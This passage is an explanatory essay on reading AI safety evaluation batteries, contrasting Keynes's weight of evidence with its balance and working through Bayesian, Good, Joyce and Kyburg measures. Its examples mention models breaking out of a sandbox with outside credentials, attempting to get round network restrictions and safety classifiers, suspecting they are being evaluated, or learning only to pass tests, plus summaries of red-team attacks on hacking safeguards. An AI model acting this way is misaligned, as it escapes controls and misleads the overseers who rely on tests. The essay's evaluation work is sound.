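# Balance and weight of evidence when safety evaluations of AI are correlated

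## What is a battery of safety evaluations meant to show?

A safety evaluation is a test that a developer or an outside examiner runs to find out whether an AI model does, or could do, a particular harmful thing. Developers of the most capable models publish the results at release in a document called a system card, which can include dozens of them. A battery is a set of evaluations that developers run on one model and report together.

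A model that has passed a whole battery of safety evaluations looks safer than one that has passed a single test, and often it is. How much safer depends on how the tests are related. Two evaluations may use the same prompts, one result may follow from another, or all of them may rest on an assumption that could be false. The number of passes can then overstate the evidence. "More evidence" is also ambiguous, because epistemologists distinguish the balance of evidence, which is how strongly it favours a conclusion, from its weight, which is how much relevant evidence there is, whichever way it points.

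### Kinds of evaluation

The simplest kind of safety evaluation is a refusal benchmark. Examiners send the model a fixed list of harmful requests and count how often it declines or gives a harmless answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its large language model Claude Opus 5 includes a typical example, with requests in seven languages from 16 areas of the company's usage policy. Opus 5 responded harmlessly to 96.34% of them without product instructions, and to 98.54% on claude.ai, the consumer site, where standing instructions precede every conversation.

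In an agent test, examiners give the model tools and a task and observe what it does as it works. Anthropic built more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and most of the tasks had no solution inside it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for an earlier model, Mythos 5.

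In a red-team exercise people play the attacker. Anthropic asked outside firms to get Opus 5 past its safeguards against misuse for hacking, and gave them a set of example tasks. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one task, with prompts that Anthropic does not expect to carry over easily to others. Testers at 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. Both 10a Labs and another firm, Grayswan, also ran programs that attack automatically, and these got nowhere either, although Grayswan's made 150 attempts at each task. (The firms attacked an earlier snapshot of the model. Anthropic is confident that the results hold for the final one.)

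Other evaluations measure what a model is capable of doing. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

A model passes an evaluation when the evaluation does not find the harmful behaviour it tests for, but few results come in that form. On the refusal benchmark, Opus 5 gave harmful help with roughly 1 request in 27. Someone has to set a threshold, such as failing any model that gives harmful help with more than 5% of requests, before that score counts as a pass or a failure.

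Developers report many evaluations together partly because no single one covers much. Harms differ, and one method can reveal a harm that another misses. In child safety tests, for example, Opus 5 responded harmlessly to every harmful request sent as a single message. In longer conversations, where a simulated user worked towards the harmful outcome step by step, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 86% of cases without product instructions, compared with 99% on claude.ai.

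Developers may also have reasons to distrust a method. Suspicion of being evaluated appeared more often in the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 than in those of any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic thinks this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict, and the company also draws on monitoring during training, internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings). OpenAI's batteries are just as mixed. Even its card for an update to existing models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), covers jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it would otherwise refuse), prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads), mental health and the deception of users.

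### The hypothesis

Nobody could say what would make the claim "the model is safe" true, even though it is the natural conclusion to draw from all these passes. On child safety alone, 100%, 86% and 99% are all correct figures for Opus 5, and whether they add up to "safe" depends on which product and which kind of conversation the reader has in mind. The problem is worse across different harms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in long conversations, the model did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on tracking and surveillance. If one reader gives "Opus 5.5 is safe" a probability of 60% and another gives it 90%, they may agree about every fact and differ only over what "safe" means.

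A claim can have a probability once it is definite enough to be true or false. For safety evaluations, a usable form is that *a named harmful behaviour occurs below a stated rate in deployment*. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 in internal use provides an example. The company found attempts to get round network restrictions or safety classifiers (programs that flag or block dangerous exchanges), and rarer attempts to reach a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. The matching hypothesis would be that Opus 5 makes such attempts in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions in Anthropic's internal use. Its denial is that the rate is 1 in 10,000 or higher.

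The setting in which a rate was measured matters as much as the rate itself. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, which let the company make it available to all users. How often Fable gives harmful help with hacking is therefore no guide to how often Mythos does.

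Safety evaluations measure how a model responds to a chosen set of requests, and do not directly measure how often it behaves unsafely in deployment. On its own set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, OpenAI found that its model GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, where the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Many benchmark designers don't account for how often real users send such requests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 79% of them reduce safety to a proportion of passes and failures. Yu and colleagues object to treating that proportion as the probability of unsafe behaviour, and propose multiplying the share of requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real use. For an old model, Claude 3 Haiku, the refusal rates are similar, at 97.8% for self-harm and 95.1%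 for hate or toxicity, but the estimated exposure is about 1 query in 100,000 for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. This method gives only a crude estimate of the rate in deployment, because it assumes that real users word their requests roughly as the benchmark does.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) sets out three requirements for inferring how a model will behave in deployment from how it behaves on a test. The sample must be large enough to tell a real difference from chance. The test inputs must represent those the model will receive in use. Good behaviour on the test must also come from a property that extends beyond the test prompts, because a model may only have learned to pass. OpenAI makes its test inputs for GPT-6 Astra somewhat more representative by drawing them partly from production, but it picks challenging requests, so the sample is not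 typical. Adding more prompts of the same sort fixes a sample that is too small, but it doesn't fix unrepresentative inputs or a model that has learned to pass. Either of those two faults can affect many evaluations at once.

### From a result to a probability

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely a claim is to be true; a fair coin lands heads with probability 0.5. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8, or 80%, is the same as odds of 4 to 1.

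The likelihood ratio measures the evidence a single result contributes. It is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here, "safe" means only that the hypothesis is true of a model, and "unsafe" that it is false. If a safe model is certain to pass a test and an unsafe one passes half the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.5 = 2.

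Bayes's rule, in its odds form, connects the two. Write $H$ for the hypothesis, $\neg H$ for its denial and $E$ for the result:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

The odds after the result are the odds before it (the prior odds) times the likelihood ratio. With a ratio of 2, prior odds of 1 to 1 become 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%.

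A safety test can be very hard to pass and still provide no evidence about whether a model is safe. Kaur considers an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models. A failed attack is equally likely with either, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that the model is safe don't change. If the attack instead succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 in favour of safety. Readers therefore need the attack's success rates against both safe and unsafe models, but usually only the rate against unsafe models is available.

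How much a clean result (no harmful answers) shows also depends on the harm rates being compared. Kaur calculates this for 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, when the question is whether a harm occurs at some rate or at half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result gives a likelihood ratio of about 14 in favor of the lower rate, which raises a 50% prior to 93%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is about 1.3, which raises the prior only to 56%. (Kaur gives the inverse ratios, with the higher rate on top.) The evidence is weaker for rare harms because a model with the higher rate would probably have produced a clean result too.

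How much several results show together depends on how they are related. Two results are conditionally independent if, given whether the hypothesis is true, learning one gives no further information about the other. An unsafe model that passes each of two such tests half the time passes both with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a safe model always passes, each pass has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of safety, and independence allows the ratios to be multiplied, giving 2 × 2 = 4. At the other extreme, one result entails another if the second must hold whenever the first does. A model that refused all 500 prompts on a list must also have refused the first 100, whether it is safe or not.

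### Six passes

Suppose a battery has six tests. A safe model always passes every test, an unsafe model passes each one half the time, and the results are independent given whether the model is safe. The prior probability that the model is safe is 50%. If it passes all six tests, each pass doubles the odds that it is safe, so the final odds are 2⁶ = 64 to 1, a probability of 64/65, or 98.5%.

| Passes | Odds that the model is safe | Probability | Rise, in percentage points |
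|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 13.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | 5.2 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97.0% | 2.9 |
| 6 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 1.5 |

Every pass has the same likelihood ratio, but each raises the probability by less than the one before because the probability is already closer to 100%. The result also depends a good deal on the prior. Someone who began at 10% would multiply odds of 1 to 9 by the same factor of 64 and finish at about 88%.

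One simplification in this example is the assumption that safe models always pass. Safe models do sometimes fail tests, yet here a single failure would reduce the probability of safety to zero, which nobody would accept for a real benchmark. If a safe model passes each test 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio for each pass drops from 2 to 1.9, and six passes still give about a 98% probability of safety.

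The assumption of independence is much harder to drop, because the figure of 64 depends entirely on it. Under that assumption, someone who knew a model was unsafe and had just watched it pass five tests would still have to put its chance of passing the sixth at exactly one half. This is hard to believe of most real batteries, since whatever got the model through five tests may well get it through another. The firms that attacked Opus 5 all worked from Anthropic's example tasks. If the safeguards have a weak spot that none of those tasks touches, all of the firms could miss it, however many hours they put in.

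How much do further passes raise the probability when the tests are not independent? And can a pass that leaves the probability unchanged still add support by adding to the weight of the evidence?

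## How does the balance of evidence differ from its weight?

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes was among the first writers to separate the balance of evidence from its weight. A new piece of relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but either way it adds to the amount of evidence available, which Keynes calls weight. He adds, metaphorically, that probability measures the difference between the favourable and the unfavourable evidence, and weight measures their sum.

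Suppose that each favourable result doubles the odds that a model is safe, each unfavourable result halves them, and the results are independent given whether the model is safe. Starting from even odds, two favourable results and one unfavourable result give odds of 2 to 1, and so do 20 favourable results and 19 unfavourable ones. The balance is the same in both cases because favourable results outnumber unfavourable ones by one, but the weight is much greater in the second case because there are 39 results instead of three.

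The weight of evidence does not depend on which side the evidence favors. Evidence that bears on the claim that a model's harm rate is below 1% bears equally on the denial of that claim, so Keynes gives both the same weight, even if one has a probability of 90% and the other 10%.

Keynes also describes two urns. The first holds equal numbers of black and white balls. The second holds them in an unknown proportion, and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 from either urn, but he thinks it obvious that the argument for this figure has more weight for the first urn.

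### Is a heavier argument more likely to be right?

Keynes thinks that a probability is always relative to a body of evidence, much as a distance is always relative to a starting point. A town may be three miles from one village and ten miles from another, and neither figure is more accurate. He therefore rejects the idea that a probability based on more evidence is more likely to be the correct one.

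Suppose an examiner judges a model 80% likely to be safe after one test and 60% likely after ten. If she reasoned correctly both times, both probabilities are correct for the evidence she had at the time. Each measures how strongly that evidence supported the claim of safety, so both would still be correct even if she later found out for certain that the model was safe.

She should still act on the 60%, because it takes into account everything she knows, not because it is more likely to be true. Keynes accepts the mathematician Bernoulli's maxim that people should use all the information they have.

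The weights of two arguments often can't be compared. Keynes thinks a comparison is always possible when both arguments have the same conclusion and one rests on all the evidence of the other plus something relevant. Ten tests, for instance, have more weight than the first nine of them. If neither body of evidence contains the other, a comparison may be impossible. For example, human testers and automated programs both attacked Claude Opus 5's hacking safeguards. Both kinds of attack bear on whether the safeguards hold, and together they have more weight than either has alone. But nobody can say which kind has more weight, because there is no way to convert hours of human effort into a number of automated attempts. Counting the tests in a battery doesn't help, because one test may provide far more relevant evidence than another.

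Keynes was unsure how much the weight of evidence mattered, and he found it difficult to think of a clear case in which it should affect what someone does.

### Jacob, Emily and the four urns

The philosopher James Joyce (2005), in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence*, gives an example in which one person's evidence has the more decisive balance and another person's has more weight. Four urns hold three balls each. The first has no blue balls, the second has one, the third has two and the fourth has three, and the rest are green. Someone chooses an urn at random and draws balls from it, returning each ball before drawing the next. Jacob and Emily know all this, and want to know the probability that the next ball will be blue. Before they see any draws, it is 1/2.

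Jacob sees five draws, all blue. This rules out the urn with no blue balls. The probability of five blue balls in a row is (1/3)⁵ from the urn with one blue ball, (2/3)⁵ from the urn with two, and 1 from the urn with three. These probabilities stand in the ratio 1 to 32 to 243, which adds up to 276. The urns were equally likely at the start, so Jacob's probability for another blue ball is now

$$\frac{1}{276}\times\frac{1}{3}+\frac{32}{276}\times\frac{2}{3}+\frac{243}{276}\times 1\approx 0.959$$

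Emily sees 20 draws, of which 17 are blue and three are green. The green balls rule out the urn with three blue balls, leaving the urns with one and two. Her results are 16,384 times as probable if the urn has two blue balls as if it has one. She is almost certain that two of the three balls are blue, and her probability that the next ball is blue is about 0.667.

Jacob's evidence favours a blue ball more decisively than Emily's does, but Emily has more evidence. (Strictly, Keynes's rule guarantees this only if Jacob's five draws are among Emily's 20. But random draws from the same urn are all alike, so it seems harmless to count them.)

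Both then see five more draws, all green. Jacob has now seen five balls of each colour, so the urn with one blue ball and the urn with two are equally likely, and his probability for blue falls from 0.959 to 0.5. Emily has seen 17 blue balls and eight green ones. Her results still favour the urn with two blue balls by 512 to 1, and her probability falls by less than 0.001.

The first of the five green balls was enough to change Jacob's mind. It ruled out the urn with three blue balls, which he had thought 88% likely, and immediately lowered his estimate to about 0.647.

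### Resilience

Emily's probability is resilient and Jacob's is not, to use a term introduced by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A probability is resilient if specified further evidence would change it very little. One way to measure this is by the largest change that any possible finding could cause. The next five draws could change Jacob's probability by at most about 0.46 and Emily's by less than 0.001.

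Keynes had already noticed that the more people know about something, the less each new item usually changes their opinion. Resilience is a sign of weight, but it can have other causes. Someone convinced from the start, without any evidence, that the urn had two blue balls would also put the probability of a blue ball at 0.667, and no run of green balls would change it. That probability is at least as resilient as Emily's.

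Joyce points out that a probability is resilient only relative to a particular kind of further data. Five more blue balls would have raised Jacob's probability only from 0.959 to about 0.994, so his view was fairly resilient to blue balls but not at all to green ones. Emily's probability hardly changes with either. But if a reliable friend saw the next ball in advance and told her its colour, her probability would go almost to 0 or 1, despite all her earlier draws.

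In Anthropic's child safety tests, Opus 5 had a perfect score on single messages but did worse in longer conversations. After the perfect score, another thousand single messages would probably not have changed anyone's estimate by much. An estimate based on the single messages could have been very resilient to more single messages but not to long conversations.

### Specificity

Joyce distinguishes a third property of evidence, specificity, which is how well the evidence discriminates between a hypothesis and its alternatives. Plentiful evidence can strongly favour a conclusion without discriminating between two quite different explanations of why the conclusion is true.

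Suppose examiners ask a model how to make a nerve agent, and it refuses. They consider three hypotheses equally likely beforehand:

- the model doesn't know how to make one;
- it knows, but reliably declines to help;
- it knows, and usually helps.

If the model always refuses under either of the first two hypotheses and refuses one time in ten under the third, a single refusal raises the probability that one of the first two is true from 67% to 95%. It doesn't help determine which of the two is true, because a refusal was certain under both, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. A thousand more refusals would practically eliminate the third hypothesis but leave the first two equally probable.

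It matters which of the two is true, because an attacker who gets around the refusals will obtain the instructions if the model can produce them, but not otherwise. To find out whether it can, examiners need a different kind of test, such as asking a version of the model that its developer has not trained to refuse.

### Other meanings of "weight of evidence"

The phrase "weight of evidence" has two other common meanings, and both are closer to balance than to Keynes's idea. The first comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German naval codes during the Second World War. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, defines the weight of evidence that a result $E$ provides for a hypothesis $H$ as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

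$$W(H:E)=\log\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid\neg H)}$$

Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so one adds the weight of evidence to the logarithm of the prior odds instead of multiplying the prior odds by a likelihood ratio. Turing called the base-10 unit a ban and a tenth of it a deciban. A deciban multiplies the odds by about 5/4, which Good thinks is about the smallest difference that human judgment can detect.

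In the earlier battery of six independent tests, where each pass doubled the odds, each pass adds about 3 decibans, for a total of about 18. The sixth pass adds as many decibans as the first, although it raises the probability of safety by much less. Good objects to measuring support by the rise in probability because a rise from 50% to 75% is the same size as a rise from 75% to 100%, but the second makes the hypothesis certain.

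Good's quantity measures a change in balance. It is negative when a result counts against the hypothesis, so opposing results cancel out. If each result doubles or halves the odds, two favourable results and one unfavourable result add up to about 3 decibans, and so do 20 favourable results and 19 unfavourable ones. Keynes would say that the second set has far more weight. The terms are easy to confuse because *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (Good, 1950) associates a gain in the logarithm of the odds with the "amount of evidence", which would also be a natural name for what Keynes meant by weight.

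Good's measure does help to explain what is right about the idea that more evidence is better. Turing showed that the weight of evidence in favour of the truth, averaged over the possible results, is never negative, so on average evidence can be expected to favour the true hypothesis. This is compatible with Keynes's view, because Turing's result concerns what to expect before the evidence comes in, while Keynes was comparing probabilities that people already have.

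The evidence can still mislead in a particular case. When the total weight is the sum of several small weights and roughly follows a normal distribution, its standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of its expected value (Good, 2003, *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence*). If the expected total is 9 decibans, a likelihood ratio of about 8 in favour of the truth, the standard deviation is also about 9, so the evidence favours the wrong hypothesis about one time in six.

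The other common meaning of "weight of evidence" is an overall judgment of which way the evidence points. The philosopher William Peden (2018) notes that lawyers typically use the phrase for the balance of the evidence on guilt or innocence. Partly for that reason, he follows Keynes in writing "weight of argument". Chemical regulators similarly use "weight of evidence" for a conclusion they reach by considering many studies of a substance together.

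Some legal scholars also use weight in Keynes's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* gives an example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, in which the prosecution presents a great deal of incriminating evidence but the accused has an unshakeable alibi. The weight of the evidence is high, but the probability of guilt is low.

In the other, 1,000 people watch a rodeo for which the organiser issued only 499 tickets. The organiser sues one spectator for getting in without paying, with no evidence except these numbers. The probability that this spectator is a gate-crasher is 0.501, just above the one half that a civil case is supposed to require, yet it seems unjust to find him liable. One possible explanation is that the evidence has too little weight. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gives another for a similar case, in which the only evidence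 that a company's bus caused an accident is the company's share of the buses in town. She argues that the problem is the lack of a causal connection between that share and the accident.

The explanation from weight also faces a puzzle. The court knows the exact proportion of gate-crashers in the crowd, as someone might know the exact proportion of white balls in Keynes's first urn, and Keynes thought this knowledge gave the argument more weight. The difference may lie in what remains unknown. Someone who knows the proportion of white balls has little else to learn about a random draw, but the court knows nothing about the man himself, such as whether anyone saw him buy a ticket. Keynes also describes weight as a comparison between relevant knowledge and relevant ignorance, which fits the rodeo case better than a simple count of the evidence.

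### Two models with the same estimated harm rate

Suppose examiners test model A on 100 prompts and get two harmful answers. They test model B on 10,000 prompts of the same kind and get 200. The estimated harm rate is 2% for both, but model B's estimate has much more weight.

The table shows what follows if the examiners treat the prompts as independent and choose a prior that makes their estimate equal to the observed proportion.

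| | Model A (2 of 100) | Model B (200 of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next answer is harmful | 2% | 2% |
| Probability that the harm rate is below 3% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Probability that the harm rate is below 1% | 26% | under 0.1% |
| Estimated rate if 10 of the next 100 answers are harmful | 6% | 2.1% |

The balance is the same for a claim about the next answer, and only the weight differs. But a safety hypothesis usually claims that the rate is below some limit, and for such a claim the balance differs too. The larger test makes it almost certain that model B's rate is below 3%, and almost certain that it isn't below 1%. The two models have the same estimated harm rate, but that fact alone leaves out most of what a developer with a limit of 3% would want to know.

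The last row shows the difference in resilience. A bad run of 100 prompts triples the estimate for model A but barely changes the one for model B. Model A's figures are also more sensitive to the choice of prior. If the examiners instead start by treating every harm rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the probability that model A's rate is below 3% drops from 80% to 59%, while the same probability for model B stays above 99.9%.

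In this example, the model with more evidence also has the narrower range of plausible harm rates. Keynes warns that more evidence often comes with a narrower range but doesn't have to. Suppose the examiners discover that half of model B's prompts went through a product that gave harmful answers 1% of the time, and half went through one that gave them 3% of the time. A customer will use one of the two products, but the examiners don't know which. The discovery is relevant to the harm rate the customer will face, so the examiners' evidence about that rate now has more weight. But they were previously confident that the rate was close to 2%, and now they have to allow for either 1% or 3%.

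## Can evidence that leaves the probability unchanged still add weight?

Suppose examiners think there is a 10% chance that a model's next answer will be harmful. They try ten prompts, get one harmful answer, and still think the chance is 10%, although they have learned something about the model. Keynes takes weight to be the amount of relevant evidence, so whether the test added weight depends on whether its result is relevant.

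### Two definitions of irrelevance

Keynes defines irrelevance in two ways. On his simple definition, new evidence $E$ is irrelevant to a claim $H$ if it leaves the probability of $H$ as it was. If $K$ stands for what the examiners already knew, this means

$$P(H\mid E\wedge K)=P(H\mid K)$$

On this definition, the ten answers are irrelevant to whether the next one will be harmful.

On his strict definition, $E$ is irrelevant only if nothing that the examiners can newly infer from it would change the probability of $H$. In symbols, there must be no statement $J$ for which

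$$P(J\mid E\wedge K)=1,\quad P(J\mid K)\neq 1,\quad P(H\mid J\wedge K)\neq P(H\mid K)$$

Evidence that is irrelevant in the strict sense is always irrelevant in the simple sense too, but the reverse doesn't hold.

Keynes wants "this evidence is relevant" and "this evidence adds weight" to mean the same thing. Only the strict definition of relevance allows that, because evidence can have favourable and unfavourable parts that cancel out. *Confirmation, Decision, and Evidential Probability* (Peden, 2017) gives the example of a detective investigating a fatal collision. One witness tells him that the driver was driving erratically, and another, equally reliable, says the driver was driving normally. Together, the two statements leave the probability of erratic driving unchanged, so they are irrelevant on the simple definition. But either statement alone would have changed the probability, so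 the pair is relevant on the strict definition.

### The same estimate from 10 trials and from 100

Parts of the ten answers also cancel each other out. To calculate the answers' effect, the examiners can describe their uncertainty about the harm rate with a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. Its mean, $a/(a+b)$, is the probability that the next answer will be harmful. If the answers are independent given the harm rate, each harmful answer adds 1 to $a$ and each harmless one adds 1 to $b$.

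Suppose the examiners start with Beta(1,9), which has a mean of 1/10. One harmful answer would raise the mean to 2/11, or about 18%. Nine harmless answers would then bring it back to 2/20, or 10%. The record of all ten answers entails that a particular one was harmful, and that fact alone would have changed the probability. The record is therefore relevant in the strict sense, and it adds weight.

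If the examiners had instead tried 100 prompts and got ten harmful answers, they would have reached Beta(11,99), again with a mean of 10%. When the mean is 10%, the standard deviation of the harm rate is $0.3/\sqrt{a+b+1}$, which shrinks as answers accumulate.

| | Before testing: Beta(1,9) | 1 harmful in 10: Beta(2,18) | 10 harmful in 100: Beta(11,99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next answer is harmful | 10% | 10% | 10% |
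| Standard deviation of the harm rate | 0.090 | 0.065 | 0.028 |
| Probability that the rate is below 20% | 87% | 92% | over 99% |
| Probability that the next answer is harmful, after five more harmful answers in a row | 40% | 28% | 14% |

As with models A and B, the extra evidence changes the probability that the rate is below a given limit. The probability that it is below 20% rises, but the probability that it is below 10% falls, from 61% before testing to 58% after ten prompts and about 53% after 100. Before testing, low rates were the most likely, and a small chance of much higher rates kept the mean at 10%. The evidence makes both the much higher rates and the very low ones less plausible.

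### Carnap's objection

The strict definition has a serious defect, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap discovered. It makes almost everything relevant to almost everything else.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is safe and, independently, a 50% chance that it rained in Oslo yesterday. Learning that it rained leaves the probability of safety at 50%, but it also entails the weaker statement that *it rained or the model is safe, or both*. That statement is true in three of the four equally likely combinations of rain and safety, and the model is safe in two of those three. Learning only the weaker statement would therefore raise the probability of safety from 50% to 67%. On the strict definition, this makes the rain relevant to the model's safety, so a report of the rain adds weight.

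Carnap showed that this happens whenever the hypothesis is neither certain nor impossible and the new fact was not already certain. Banning inferences to "either/or" statements doesn't solve the problem, because Peden gets the same result from "if it didn't rain, the model is safe", which classical logic also lets us infer from the fact that it rained.

The philosopher Ken Gemes keeps the idea that evidence is relevant if part of it is relevant, but he defines "part" more narrowly. Peden objects that this definition leaves out evidence that confirms a refutation. If a model has given one harmful answer, the probability that it *never* gives harmful answers is zero, and no part of any later result can change that. A second harmful answer still seems relevant, because the examiners may have misread the first.

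For a record of test results, examiners may only need to decide in advance that its parts are the individual answers. That makes the ten answers relevant and the weather irrelevant. It doesn't define relevance in general, but examiners rarely need a general definition.

### Popper's paradox of ideal evidence

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1958 that evidence of this kind refutes the idea that a probability can measure how rational it is to believe something. Stigler (2024) reprints the argument in *Bayesian issues in the 1950s*.

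Popper considers the claim that a particular penny will land heads on some future toss. Before anyone has tossed the penny, a believer in subjective probability may give this claim a probability of 1/2. Someone then reports that in a million tosses the penny landed heads 500,000 times, give or take 20. The probability is still 1/2, so the report is irrelevant to the claim, and a person with no statistics about the penny should believe the claim exactly as strongly as someone who has seen a million tosses. Popper calls this the paradox of ideal evidence because the report fits the original probability perfectly.

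The statistician L. J. Savage wrote to Popper that he saw no paradox, because the two people disagree about other claims, such as whether the next two tosses will both land heads. After a million balanced tosses, the probability of two heads is 1/4. (Savage added that one must rule out a penny that tends to alternate between heads and tails, since that would also produce a balanced total.) But a person who knows nothing about the penny should not say 1/4, because that would treat the first toss as no guide to the second. If she thinks every possible bias is equally likely, her probability for two heads is 1/3, since a first head is some evidence that the penny favours heads.

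The two people's probabilities also differ in resilience. Ten heads in a row would raise the probability of another head from 50% to 92% for the person who began with no evidence, but only to about 50.0005% for the person who had seen a million balanced tosses. Stigler argues that Popper looked only at the average of a person's opinion about the penny's bias. The full opinion is a distribution over possible biases, and the million tosses concentrate it tightly around 1/2.

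Popper's reply to Savage didn't address the point about two heads, and he reprinted his argument almost unchanged in 1959. Savage's answer shows that subjective probabilities can represent the difference between having no evidence and having balanced evidence. But as Peden notes, Popper also complained that the report comes out as irrelevant to the *single* toss. Nothing Savage wrote changes that, as long as relevance means changing the probability.

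Under the strict definition, the report is relevant because it entails that there were at least 499,980 heads. Someone who started with every bias equally likely and learned only this would raise the probability of heads on the next toss to about 75%. Carnap's objection makes this result less significant, since the same definition also makes the weather in Oslo relevant to the toss.

In 1992, Rod O'Donnell, a scholar of Keynes's philosophy, proposed extending the strict definition so that evidence also counts as relevant if it entails a statement whose denial is relevant. According to Peden, O'Donnell applies this to the statement that the penny's long-run frequency of heads is close to 1/2. Learning that this statement is true leaves the probability of heads at 1/2, but learning that it is false would supposedly change that probability.

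Peden objects that the addition is unnecessary, because the strict definition already makes the report relevant. It also doesn't help with Carnap's objection, because it only makes more things relevant. The argument Peden describes also makes two claims about the penny that can't both be true. Keynes notes that if a statement leaves a probability unchanged, so does its denial. Someone who learns that the frequency is *not* close to 1/2, and has no idea whether the penny favours heads or tails, should still give heads a probability of 1/2.

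### Kyburg's measure of weight

Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, answers both of Popper's complaints by replacing single probabilities with intervals. He uses the philosopher Henry Kyburg's theory of Evidential Probability, in which every probability comes from what a person knows about frequencies. Someone who knows nothing about how often a coin lands heads gives heads the interval from 0 to 1. After 3,000 tosses, half of them heads, the interval might shrink to 0.47–0.53. The report of those tosses is relevant because it changed the interval, even though its midpoint is still 0.5.

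Kyburg also suggested using the width of the interval to measure weight. In Peden's version, if the interval runs from $x$ to $y$, the weight is

$$1-(y-x)$$

The 3,000 tosses raise the weight from 0 to 0.94. This measure also avoids Carnap's problem, because a weather report contains no information about how often models are safe and so doesn't change the interval.

The examiners can apply the measure to the harm rate. If they start with no information and accept standard 95% confidence intervals, one harmful answer in ten gives a range of about 0.3% to 44.5% and a weight of 0.56. Ten harmful answers in 100 give a range of about 4.9% to 17.6% and a weight of 0.87.

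These numbers depend partly on the confidence level the examiners require. The interval of 0.47–0.53 for 3,000 tosses corresponds to a confidence level of about 99.9%. At 95% it would be about 0.48–0.52, and the same tosses would have a weight of 0.96 instead of 0.94.

The measure also has a maximum. Someone who already knows that exactly half of all tosses of this type of coin land heads has an interval of zero width and a weight of 1, so further evidence cannot add weight. Peden replies that further tosses make the existing evidence more *reliable*, which he considers separate from its weight. He would say the same about a second harmful answer from a model that has already given one. This saves the measure, but weight then no longer covers everything people gain by collecting more evidence. Peden also concedes that few people who work on imprecise probabilities accept Kyburg's theory.

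### Joyce's measure of weight

James Joyce, who devised the four urns, proposed a measure that uses ordinary probabilities. It is for claims that have an objective chance of being true. Let $X$ be the claim that the next answer will be harmful, and let $\mathrm{ch}(X)=x$ mean that the chance of this, the harm rate, is $x$. The weight of evidence $E$ for $X$ is

$$W(X,E)=\sum_x\Big|P(\mathrm{ch}(X)=x\mid E)\,\big(x-P(X\mid E)\big)^2-P(\mathrm{ch}(X)=x)\,\big(x-P(X)\big)^2\Big|$$

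For each possible harm rate $x$, the second product in the formula is based on the examiners' opinions before they saw the evidence. It is the squared distance between $x$ and their overall estimate, multiplied by the probability that $x$ is the true rate. A rate contributes a lot if it is both plausible and far from the estimate. The first product is the same quantity after the evidence. The vertical bars give the size of the change, whether it was a rise or a fall, and $W$ is the sum of these sizes over all the rates.

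Suppose the harm rate must be 0%, 10% or 20%, and the examiners initially think these equally likely. After testing, they assign a probability of 0.8 to the 10% rate and 0.1 to each of the others. Their estimate of the harm rate is 10% both before and after testing. To find the weight of the evidence, we multiply each rate's probability by its squared distance from the estimate, then add up the changes in these products. The product for the 10% rate stays at zero. For each of the other rates, it falls from 1/3 × 0.1² = 0.0033 to 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, so the weight is about 0.0047.

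Because of the vertical bars, $W$ doesn't show whether evidence sharpened or blurred an opinion. If the examiners started out 80% sure of the middle rate, and a discovery then made them think all three rates equally likely, that discovery would also have a weight of 0.0047.

The measure has another limitation when a claim is already settled. The driver in the detective's case either drove erratically or didn't, so the chance that he did is now 1 or 0. If the two witnesses leave the detective's probability unchanged, they also leave every term in the formula unchanged, so $W$ is zero even though the witnesses added weight on Keynes's strict definition. The same would be true of conflicting evidence about whether a model knows how to make a nerve agent.

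### Weight and probable error

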